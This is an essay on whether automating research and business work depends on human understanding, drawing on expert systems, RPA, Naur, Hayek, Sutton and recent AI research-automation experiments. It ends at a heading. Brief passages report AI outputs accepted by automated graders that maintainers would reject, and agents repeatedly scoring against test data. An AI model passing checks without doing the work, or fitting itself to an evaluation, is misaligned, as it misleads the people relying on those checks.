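# Does automating research and business work depend on human understanding of the problem?

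## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A long-standing view in computing and management is that people can automate only what they understand. On this view, somebody must know what a piece of work is for, how it is done and what a good result looks like before a machine can do it. If this is right, artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot take over scientific research or run a business unless people who know the field supply that knowledge, and AI cannot take over designing automation either.

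Companies mostly meet the view as practical advice. In *Map Out Your Workflows*, a guide from Columbia University's engineering school, Chilton tells them to know exactly what AI agents must accomplish before using them. (An agent is an AI model that takes many steps to reach a goal, using tools such as a computer.) She warns that in most workplaces this knowledge is scattered across emails, chat messages and informal agreements. Ethan Mollick describes the same mess in *The Bitter Lesson versus the Garbage*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, but suggests that companies might not need to understand it. A company might define what a good sales report looks like and train AI to produce one without ever learning how its own staff used to do it. Mollick leaves the question open and expects the companies now betting on either answer to settle it.

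### From expert systems to software robots

The claim took its modern form among the builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe these as programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of a narrow field, often in the form of if-then rules. Mycin, a medical program, used such rules to link symptoms to diseases and had no model of how a disease causes a symptom. Specialists called knowledge engineers got the rules by interviewing or testing human experts, and the difficulty of doing so became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The book chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* credits the idea to Edward Feigenbaum's work of 1977 and adds that many tasks have no human expert to interview.

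R1, later renamed XCON, illustrates the labour involved. It checked customers' orders for VAX computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, added missing parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. The 1980 prototype had roughly 750 rules. More than 50 person-years of further work brought the total to about 3,500, and the program eventually configured over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders. Bobrow and colleagues report that, of the 2,500 rules the team added, a little under 40 percent made major refinements to the program's knowledge, about 35 percent dealt with new types of machine, and about 15 percent widened the task to include matters such as laying out cables. Maintenance remained expensive, but the savings justified it.

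R1 fits the claim in that its rules came from people, but it fits less well with the idea that understanding has to come first. Digital had a group sort the program's errors into kinds (wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input) and made a specific person responsible for fixing each kind, so some of the knowledge was discovered only because an imperfect program was already running. One expert may not have held all of it, either. At Xerox, the builders of Pride, a program for designing the paper path inside copiers, found the knowledge spread across many engineers, some of whom could produce a plausible design but could not work out whether it would meet the requirements. The builders expected some design knowledge to be missing at every stage, and settled for a program that would assist engineers.

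Robotic process automation (RPA) requires much less understanding of the problem. HFS Research's *The New RPA Manifesto* dates the concept to a report the firm published in 2012. Willcocks and Lacity (2015), in *Businesses will increasingly use robots to deal with the explosion of data*, explain that the term usually means configuring software to do jobs such as moving data from emails and spreadsheets into a company's central records. The person who sets up the software has to know the steps but not the reasons for them. An article in the LSE Business Review calls this "as-is" automation, because the user programs the robot for specific scenarios within the applications that staff already use.

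Robotic process automation (RPA) suits a narrow range of work. Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015) think it works best on high-volume, standardised processes that are mature and stable. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016) reports an annual return of up to 200 percent, though Blue Prism, which sells RPA software, was launch sponsor of the research project that produced the first working paper on the case, by Lacity, Willcocks and Craig. On other kinds of work, RPA has the same weakness as earlier hand-written programs. An LSE Business Review article on the history of automation notes that computers struggled with any situation the programmer had not anticipated.

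### Five jobs in any piece of work

"Understanding" is too broad a term to test. Any piece of work involves five tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do: choosing the goal, framing the problem, finding a method, carrying it out and judging the result. A robotic process automation (RPA) program only carries out the method. People do the other four tasks, either before it runs or afterwards.

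Suppose a manufacturer wants to automate the payment of supplier invoices. Its manual has one rule, which is to pay an invoice if it matches both the purchase order and the delivery record, and otherwise to hold it. One clerk knows of an exception that is not in the manual. A small foundry always bills for the whole order when it ships the first half, and she pays at once because the purchasing manager agreed to this years ago, when the foundry was short of cash and nobody else could cast the part.

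The finance director chooses the goal, which is to pay correct invoices on time with less staff time. Framing the problem means deciding which documents matter, what the system may do (pay, hold, ask someone) and which cases it has to handle. The problem space is the whole range of possible goals, actions, constraints and outcomes of a task, including exceptions nobody has written down. A specification states what to do and what counts as success, precisely enough for someone else to act on it. The company also wants the foundry to survive, a goal that is part of the problem space but that nobody has included in the specification.

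Finding the method could mean coding the manual's rule or training a model on past payments. Carrying it out means reading, comparing and paying invoices. A verifier, which can be a program, measurement, proof checker or person, then decides whether the result is good. If the company writes both the new system and the verifier from the manual, the system will hold the foundry's invoice. The verifier will count that as a success, so the company won't discover the mistake until the foundry stops sending castings.

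Somebody could get the exception into the system by asking the clerk, provided she thinks to mention the foundry. Her knowledge of it is process knowledge, which is knowledge of how work in a particular organisation is actually done, rather than how the documents describe it. She could state this exception in a sentence. Tacit knowledge, such as her feeling that a certain invoice looks forged, is harder to get at because people use it but cannot fully put it into words. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox. Asking her boss may not help. Mollick retells a study by Ruthanne Huising in which a manager walked a chief executive through a map of how his own company worked. The chief executive put his head on the table and admitted that his understanding of the company had been imaginary.

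An AI system with access to the payment records could also find, without an explanation from anyone, that the clerk pays every foundry invoice early. It could not tell from the payments alone whether the clerk was following an agreement or repeating a mistake. To find out, it would need to read the purchasing manager's old email or ask the manager.

Research divides in the same way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a technique for training AI models that would match the gains from a recent human-made technique the agents had never seen. Owen and Bye chose the goal. They also did much of the framing by picking the technique to match, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to find a method and run the experiments. Their work was judged by comparing its gains with those of the human-made technique.

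A researcher who starts with only a hunch that models could learn more from their mistakes still has to decide whether the hunch is worth six months of work and what result would confirm or refute it. In open-ended research like this, choosing the hypotheses, the evidence and the standard of success is part of the task. It requires research taste, the ability to judge, before seeing the results, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

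Human knowledge can also enter through the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and so makes it an agent. Mollick's example is Manus, an agent whose builders wrote hundreds of lines of instructions, including how to draw up a to-do list. When Manus completes a task, some of the credit for the method belongs to its builders. OpenAI instead trained a rival, ChatGPT agent, by rating its finished results.

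### Automating automation

Designing an automation is itself work. Someone has to watch a clerk, decide which part of her job to automate, and write and test the program. "Automating automation" means giving this work to a system that studies the process and builds the automation itself.

*Discovering Executable Routine Specifications From User Interaction Logs* (Leno, Augusto and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system for office routines, called Robidium. Analysts normally look for routines through interviews, walk-throughs and job shadowing, which find the most visible ones but miss the many less common ones. Robidium starts from a log of a worker's clicks, copies and edits in spreadsheets and web browsers. It cleans the log, splits it into segments, finds sequences of actions that recur often and identifies which of them a machine could perform. It then merges routines that do the same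 thing in different ways. Each remaining routine becomes an executable specification $(c, \Lambda)$, where $c$ is the sequence of actions and $\Lambda$ is a set of data transformations. Each transformation lists the fields the worker read, the fields the worker filled in and the function that computes the second from the first. A robotic process automation (RPA) tool can run the specification.

In a sample log from Leno and colleagues, a worker copies student records from a spreadsheet into a university's web form. The date 11/04/1986 becomes 11-04-1986. A student living in Germany gets the status "International", and one living in Australia gets "Domestic". Nobody has stated either rule, but a program can infer both from the data. When Leno and colleagues tested a system for doing this, people still judged the methods it found. The system found the routines that the researchers knew to be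 in a log, and on real-life logs it found routines that the users themselves recognised as automatable.

Robidium would have trouble with the foundry's invoices. They come only a few times a year, so a search for frequent sequences may miss them. Cleaning the log carries a similar risk. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (2025) addresses the problem of stray actions, which lead weaker techniques to extract faulty routines. But a rare, deliberate exception can look the same as a stray action in a record of clicks.

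AI companies have their own version, AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes each generation of systems as contributing to the next. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Technical primer* of November 2026 reports that agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects AI systems propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so they have kept the first of the five jobs and much of the last.

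If AI systems took over those as well, and each generation developed the next with little or no human work, the result would be recursive self-improvement. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen objects to using the term this broadly. When Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the idea in 2008, he meant only a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. The broad sense is the relevant one here, because a company of automated researchers would need no human to understand the research even if none of them rewrote its own code.

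### Four readings of the claim

People who say that automation depends on human understanding may mean any of four things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The strictest version of the claim is that human understanding is necessary in principle, so no future system could do without it. Refuting this would take only one clear case in which a system framed a problem, found a method and judged the result correctly when nobody had supplied the relevant knowledge. Tasks that have no human experts are a natural place to look for one. But it is hard to agree on what counts as supplying knowledge. AI models train on vast amounts of human writing, so a defender of the claim can trace almost any success back to something a person once wrote, and can add that somebody switched the system on for a purpose. If both replies are allowed, almost nothing could refute the claim,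 and it can't help a company decide whether it needs its clerk. A fair test has to specify beforehand which knowledge the system must not have, such as any account of the foundry agreement, or any paper on the technique that the agents are supposed to discover.

A more modest claim is that today's systems need human understanding. The direct test is to give one system the same task twice, once with an expert's specification and once with only a broad goal and access to the records. Equal results would count against the claim for that task. A worse result without the expert would support it, but only after the experimenters had ruled out other explanations, such as too little computing power or broken tools. A failure by a model from two years ago is weak evidence about current models, and no number of such failures would prove that systems can't work without human understanding.

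Many practitioners would claim only that understanding makes automation cheaper or more reliable. A comparison would count against this claim if expert knowledge brought no improvement, or too little to justify the effort of collecting it. That effort can be large, as R1 showed, and a firm that spends months mapping its processes has to weigh that time against the errors the map prevents. Averages can mislead because the clerk's knowledge may make no difference on hundreds of invoices and then keep the company from losing its only supplier of castings.

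Finally, people may choose to keep human understanding in the process for the sake of responsibility or safety. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that science should do this. They assume that AI does the core work of science better than people, with fewer errors, less bias and less effort, but they still want research to remain human-led. They would let scientists delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still explain, defend and contest the resulting claims and keeps the skills to do so. They also argue that accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

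Heidari and Mohseni grant that AI has the skill, so no demonstration of it can refute that position. Evidence that following the position would do harm can count against it. They accept that people might die because science is slower, but reply that doctors can use a treatment that has passed clinical trials while researchers are still working out why it works. In extreme urgency, they would put speed first. They also argue that people who understand a system's results can catch its errors. Studies showing that the people in charge routinely approve results they cannot follow would weaken this argument, and Heidari and Mohseni say it would matter less if alignment were solved and people could verify that it was. Their other reasons are that understanding is valuable in itself and that a society should decide for itself what to pursue. Measurements of AI performance cannot test either of these.

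## Arguments that automation needs human understanding, and the replies

Most of the arguments that automation needs human understanding are older than the AI systems people now apply them to. They were originally about craftsmen, compilers, planned economies or control systems, and several of them establish only a narrower claim.

### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. In 2014 the economist David Autor named the consequence for automation Polanyi's paradox, according to the blogger davidlxu in *Michael Polanyi*. Programmers can give a computer only the rules that somebody can state, so they cannot automate the part of skilled work that depends on knowledge nobody can state.

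This was a fair description of R1 and of robotic process automation, where a person had to enter every rule. It does not fit systems that learn from examples. Nobody can write down how to recognise a face, but a neural network can learn the pattern from thousands of photographs that people have labelled. The AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati called the outcome "Polanyi's Revenge" in 2021, because engineers now build networks with abilities that neither the engineers nor the networks can explain.

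In science, many of the examples that AI would need to learn from are missing. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, point out that journal articles almost never describe failed attempts. Researchers and technicians remember these failures and discuss them over lunch or at conferences, but a laboratory loses some of that knowledge when a postdoc leaves. AI developers also have access to only part of the published record. About 35 percent of the publications in Dimensions, a large research database, are open access, and publishers' known deals with AI companies raise the available share to a little under half. Georgescu and Narayanamurti think AI has done well in mathematics partly because mathematics is among the most formalised and best documented sciences.

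Much of this knowledge is missing only because nobody wrote it down. Georgescu and Narayanamurti accept this and suggest that AI tools could collect failures from electronic lab notebooks. They are less hopeful about manual skill, since watching a film of a procedure is a poor substitute for doing it, and they expect that robots will have to practise in the laboratory as doctoral students do. But a robot that learns by practising also acquires the skill without anybody explaining it. The remaining problem from Polanyi's paradox is a shortage of records and practice, and nobody knows how much this shortage matters. To help find out, Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose training one model only on what worked in a field and another on the failures as well, then comparing them.

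### Programming as theory building

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the code is secondary. Although anyone can read the whole program, he thought the most important part of this tacit knowledge was missing from it. He called the understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

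Naur argued that people will have to modify any useful program because the world changes. To modify it well, they must recognize how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Nobody can reduce recognizing such similarities to criteria, just as nobody can do so for recognizing faces or tunes. He concluded that no document can convey the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called its theory, so the program depends on the people who have that understanding.

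His main evidence came from a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and the first group's advice. In several proposals, it still ignored facilities that the documents described at length and added patches that would have wrecked the design. Members of the first group saw this at once and suggested simple changes within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

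Naur concluded that a program dies when its team breaks up, even if it goes on running, and that reviving its theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". His compiler example shows only that one capable group failed to get the theory from the documents. Soon afterwards he calls revival "at best costly" and warns that the new theory may differ from the old one, which is a much weaker objection. Ryle argued that intelligent work can't consist entirely of following rules, because people would need further rules for applying the rules, and so on without end. This doesn't show that revival is impossible for a trained neural network, which doesn't work from a list of stated rules either.

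A post on the programming site ratfactor applies the argument to language models. It argues that theories come from doing the work, while a language model takes in only the text that the work left behind, so any appearance of a theory is an illusion. This argument was more persuasive before models became agents. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Goedecke observes that agents' logs are full of guesses about how a program works, followed by tests and revised guesses, and that agents sometimes find a bug before he does. He still discards about 90 percent of their output, mostly because it doesn't fit his own theory of the system. He sees a larger problem in agents' inability to keep a theory they have built. They have to start again each session, like a team that has just inherited a stranger's program.

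*Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues against Naur that because agents retain nothing between sessions, a program's theory must be stored outside them, mainly in the code, where others can inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for well-written prose. But agents' need for a written theory is not evidence that a theory can be written down.

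*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a test. It set agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage an agent received a new requirement and the code it had written so far, but not the earlier conversation. One problem began with a tool for searching Python files and later required it to handle other languages and match code by structure as well as text. The best agent, running GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of stages, and no agent solved a whole problem. In 77 percent of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated, much as in Naur's compiler. Instructions to write good code made the first version cleaner, but the code then deteriorated just as quickly.

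Human programmers' code also deteriorated in the 473 public projects that Orlanski and colleagues used for comparison, though less often and to a lesser degree. Every agent in the study's main results lost its earlier conversation, so it is unclear whether the agents' code deteriorated because of forgetting or poor design. Stronger models have appeared since the study.

Agents succeeded on a much larger job. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another with a model from Anthropic, which employs Sumner and owns Bun. The agents translated the original 535,496 lines in 11 days, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Willison (2026) notes that the new version had its first stable release in August 2026. Anthropic reports that its developers moved ten code packages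 to new languages in one month.

The Bun translation is weaker evidence against Naur than its size suggests. Sumner had written the first version of Bun. He spent about three hours working out with the model how patterns in the old language should map onto the new one, then watched the agents' output and corrected the process when it went wrong. He also kept the existing architecture, so the agents did not have to redesign the program for new demands. In Naur's hard case, by contrast, the demands change and everyone who understood the program has left.

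### Dispersed local knowledge

Perhaps no single person ever holds the whole theory of a program. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) reports from interviews that the theory develops between people who know different things, such as the science, the software and how the program runs in practice. Friedrich Hayek made a similar but more general argument about economies in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). An economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. Only the people directly involved have this knowledge, it keeps changing, and they cannot pass all of it to a central office, so a central planner will make worse decisions than they would.

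In the case of automation, the planner is a system that head office has designed from the manual, and the foundry's invoices are the kind of fact it lacks. The argument is a sound warning against that sort of system. But Hayek was objecting to central control, and his own solution needs very little understanding. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less of it. They each know their own business, but hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin, and nobody has to understand the whole market.

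An AI agent could also gain local knowledge of a company if the company gives it access to its email and staff. Staff may not cooperate, though. Georgescu and Narayanamurti note that people with tacit knowledge often have little reason to share it, because it gives them a competitive advantage. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), which draws on a roundtable discussion, predicts a lasting division in which agents provide knowledge of software engineering and people provide knowledge of the organisation. Whether this division lasts will depend partly on how much organisational knowledge companies make available to agents.

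Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes from Hayek the idea that some information does not exist until people act, so access alone cannot provide it. Customers, for example, may not know whether they want a product at a certain price until they see it in a shop. Reed infers that even an arbitrarily intelligent system could not simulate the answer from inside a data centre. That seems right for many products, but a human manager does not know the answer either and finds out by putting the product on sale, which an AI system with permission to sell things could also do.

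### The evaluation ceiling

Suppose an AI system redesigns the manufacturer's purchasing and nobody in the company can tell whether the new arrangement is any good. The company can adopt it only on faith. People can rely on a result only as far as they can judge it, which requires understanding the field. So automation is dependable only as far as human understanding extends.

People do use results beyond that point. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional software developers in Bangladesh. About 93 percent agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards, and 99 percent had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most programmers could probably say the same about their colleagues' code, so the survey doesn't show how much harm the missing understanding did. It does show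 that the ceiling limits justified trust but has little effect on use.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people find errors in code they wrote with and without a language model. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short piece of Java unaided and another with a model's help, then searched both for errors the experimenters had planted. On average, they found 11 percent more errors in the code they had written unaided and finished searching it 20 percent faster. Understanding gained by doing the work thus helped people check it, though the advantage was modest and each program was only one method long. Participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

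People can judge work without the understanding needed to do it, and the argument wrongly assumes they can't. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes a fair number of attempts, but a person who knows no method of factoring can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication, and so can a program.

The translation added more than a million lines, far more than Sumner could review, so he depended on automatic checks. Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks, written in a language that the translation did not affect. Sumner also had at least two more copies of the model review each change. These copies received the new code without the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume the code was wrong. One caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

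Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, anticipates the objection that the task was easy because the agents could compare their work with the old program. He answers that AI can produce highly complex software if it has a verification system and proper direction. That is true, but people had built Bun's tests over several years, and those tests reflected much of what they knew about how Bun should behave.

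Automatic checks can also measure the wrong thing. Reed cites a finding that the people who maintain real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems fix problems in those projects. The manufacturer's verifier had the same fault when it counted a late payment to the foundry as a success. A company that checks results automatically therefore needs grounds for trusting the check instead of grounds for trusting each result.

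Those grounds need not include understanding either. The company could try the system on a few suppliers for a year and see whether deliveries continued. This works when results come quickly and are easy to recognise. A laboratory choosing a research programme may wait twenty years to learn whether it chose well, so it would have to rely on the judgement of a person or an AI.

### Two theorems

Some defenders of the claim try to prove it with the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other. A successful method must therefore contain assumptions that suit its problem, and these defenders argue that a human who understands the problem must have put them there.

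A small example shows why the theorem holds. The manufacturer has three suppliers, A, B and C, and the clerk either pays each one early or doesn't, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible patterns. A learner sees what the clerk does with A and B and has to predict what the clerk does with C. Suppose it always guesses that the clerk treats C the same way as B.

| A | B | C | Guess for C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
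| yes | yes | yes | yes | right |
| yes | yes | no | yes | wrong |
| yes | no | yes | no | wrong |
| yes | no | no | no | right |
| no | yes | yes | yes | right |
| no | yes | no | yes | wrong |
| no | no | yes | no | wrong |
| no | no | no | no | right |

It is right in four cases out of eight, which is no better than tossing a coin. A cleverer rule would not help. The rows come in pairs that agree on A and B and differ on C. The learner sees the same thing in both rows of a pair, so it makes the same guess, and that guess is right in exactly one of them. If $L$ is any learner and $f$ is the pattern, then

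$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{f} \mathbf{1}\big[L(f(A), f(B)) = f(C)\big] = \frac{4}{8} = \frac{1}{2},$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.

The average gives all eight patterns equal weight, which assumes that the clerk's treatment of A and B is no guide to C. Real clerks are more regular. If this clerk treats all suppliers alike, only the first and last rows are possible, and guessing that C is treated like B is always right. So a learner does need some assumption that fits the world, but the proof does not specify where it must come from. A programmer might write it in, or a model might acquire it by training on the payment records of a thousand other companies. The theorem also applies to a human trainee who has watched the clerk deal with A and B, so if it ruled out machines that nobody had instructed, it would rule out uninstructed people too.

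*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, presents the theorem stated in its title. A regulator is anything that responds to a system to control an outcome, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold. The argument is that if control requires a model, whoever automates the control of a business must understand the business.

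The theorem itself is more modest. The system is in some state $s$, the regulator makes a response $r$, and the two together determine an outcome $z$. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$. Suppose that in one and the same state the regulator sometimes acts so as to produce outcome $z_1$ and sometimes so as to produce $z_2$. It could always choose the action leading to whichever outcome is already more common overall. That would concentrate the probabilities and lower the entropy, so the original regulator was not the best one. If two actions lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them for simplicity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore makes one fixed response to each state, $r = h(s)$, and Conant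 and Ashby call this mapping a model.

Critics dispute whether the mapping $h$ deserves to be called a model. A regulator that does the same thing whatever happens also satisfies $r = h(s)$, but it models nothing in the ordinary sense. John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) raises similar objections and proves a stronger result. In his version, the regulator must store information from its observations before it learns which of many tasks it will face. To do as well as possible on all of them, it has to keep everything its observations reveal about the state of the system, which is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense.

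Even Wentworth's version requires only that the regulator have the model. A tenant can set a thermostat to 20 degrees without knowing how heat moves through a building. If an AI system runs the purchasing office, these results are a reason to expect that the system has to model its suppliers in some way, but not that the finance director does.

### Practice and feedback

Reed thinks that for most kinds of work, a system can get its model only through practice. He disputes the prediction that AI systems that have taken over AI research will soon become superhuman at everything else. He argues that nobody becomes good at most things without practising them. AI companies lack the data their systems would need to practise most jobs, and in his view simulation cannot supply it. He concludes that AI will become competent in most fields only by working in them, and that a data centre cut off from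 the economy will not produce general superintelligence.

Reed compares training language models on most tasks to training a chess program on commentary without any games. The internet is full of advice about running a company but has few step-by-step records of anybody doing it. Programming is the exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself. Reed also mentions Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, which says an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single failure. He suggests this would hardly be worth the effort if skill in one field carried over easily to others. He admits that his view of what data the companies hold is partly a guess.

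One objection is that future models may learn from far fewer examples. Reed replies that this won't help where no relevant examples exist. A better objection is that a model could learn on the job, as capable people do when they move to a new field. Reed doubts that isolated AI researchers could develop such a model, because they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on. This may be true of researchers in a sealed data centre, but companies that sell AI to thousands of businesses do have such problems to test on.

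Reed's argument supports the claim about human understanding less than it first appears to. People can give useful feedback without being able to explain what is wrong. A customer who returns a badly designed chair gives the designer useful information, even if she can say only that it's uncomfortable. Reed also expects wide deployment to bring the missing skills eventually. In his argument, people control the pace because they decide where AI systems may work and which data the systems get, but they don't need to know how the work is done.

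### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that human knowledge of a field is usually a distraction for people building AI. Sutton finds that over 70 years of research, researchers repeatedly built in what they knew, which helped at first, but progress then stalled and general methods that relied heavily on computing power overtook theirs. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with programs that learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning.

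This history most directly weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, since the winning programs did not need an expert's account of the skill. It also suggests a different response to Naur and Hayek, which is to give a system the means to find theories and local facts instead of writing them in. The no-free-lunch theorem requires only that a method contain some assumptions, and Sutton's methods do, such as the built-in invariances of networks that process images. Self-play even provides the practice that Reed asks for. But Sutton's examples do little to answer the argument from the evaluation ceiling, because the rules of chess determine who has won, and no such rules exist for judging a company's purchasing or a scientist's choice of question.

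People also did more in these successes than Sutton emphasises. They chose the games, collected the recordings and decided what would count as recognising a word correctly. Of the five jobs, machines took over finding the method, while people still chose the goal and framed the problem. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), reposting Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply, and what researchers should do about the rest.

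Still, the knowledge that people supplied was often much slighter than the knowledge that proved unnecessary. Someone who types up a recording needs to understand the words but doesn't need to know any phonetics. Sutton's lesson is also about the long run, which he expects to arrive because computing keeps getting cheaper. He grants that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term". Even if everything in his essay is right, a manufacturer that wants its invoices paid correctly by next spring could still benefit from talking to the clerk.

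## Experiments in which people fix the target and AI searches for the method

Sutton drew his examples from chess, Go and speech recognition. Researchers have since applied the same approach, a search guided by a score, to research itself. People choose a number for an AI system to improve, do most of the framing and set the standard for judging results. The system searches for a method and carries it out.

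The experiments all use a version of the same loop. It starts from working code, such as a program that trains a small language model, and a score for that code. An AI model reads both and proposes a change. A computer runs the changed program, and an evaluator that people set up beforehand scores it. If the score has improved, the new version replaces the old one or joins a pool of versions worth developing. Otherwise the loop usually discards it. The model then uses a record of what has worked so far to propose another change. People don't have to know why a change helps, but they do have to supply the starting code, the score, the budget and the rules about what the model may not change.

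### Many trials, mostly small gains

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, runs this loop over a population of programs. One of its targets was to reduce the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. According to the article *Recursive Self-Improvement*, AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. It also sped up a routine used in training Gemini, Google's AI model, by 23 percent. People did not supply the 48-multiplication method, but they understood the matrix problem well enough to know what to count, and a program can check by algebra that a method gives the right product.

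In autoresearch, which the programmer Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, an AI agent edits one file to lower one number. The file is a script that trains a small language model for about five minutes, and the agent may change anything in it. The number is the model's error on text outside its training data. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together. They cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these changes when he tuned the code by hand, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. Most adjusted constants or added a missing multiplier, and some only changed the random seed. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the agent's edits resembled a search over settings and did worse than two classical optimisation methods that don't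 use a language model.

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a better comparison of tuning with deeper ideas. It is a public contest to train a model of GPT-2's size to a fixed error as quickly as possible. Entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 between May 2024 and early 2026. The largest conceptual advances came from people. One was Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights) that adjusts each change so that no single direction dominates. It cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Another entrant added connections that skip layers, an idea taken from a 2015 design for processing images, and saved a further 8 percent. AI systems contributed improvements such as replacing slow loops with faster library calls (about 1.2 percent) and merging two operations on the chip (about 0.9 percent).

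The company Prime Intellect later ran 10,000 automated trials on NanoGPT training and beat the human baseline. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a search over training configurations, so it is better evidence of persistence than of the ability to invent something like the Muon optimizer.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Agents have also found methods that are hard to dismiss as tuning. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems cleverer than themselves. A small, weak model labels some data, with mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the lost performance that a training method recovers:

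$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct labels would reach 80 percent, a method that brings the student to 75 percent scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of preferences between chat replies. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Some of the agents' methods used approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. In one, which scored 0.75, the agent used the strong model's internal representations of the examples to choose which half of the data to keep, based partly on whether similar examples had the same label.

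The comparison favored the agents, because the people were tuning older methods and the agents worked for a combined 800 hours. Agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data partly served as practice data. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming, and one worked on both while the other worked only on mathematics. A third trial, at the scale Anthropic uses for its products, gave an improvement of half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they implemented the method poorly in that trial.

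Human guidance helped the agents only when it was loose. When each agent started with a different, vaguely worded direction, the group improved faster and reached a higher final score than when the agents chose their own directions and converged on a few approaches. In smaller trials during development, the agents did worse with a fixed workflow or with a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. People also chose the problem, defined the score and built the datasets. For example, they balanced right and wrong answers at each level of difficulty so that an agent could not guess the labels from difficulty alone. The newsletter Import AI (2026) nevertheless called proposing directions the only meaningful role a human played in the research.

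### Ten failures in small models

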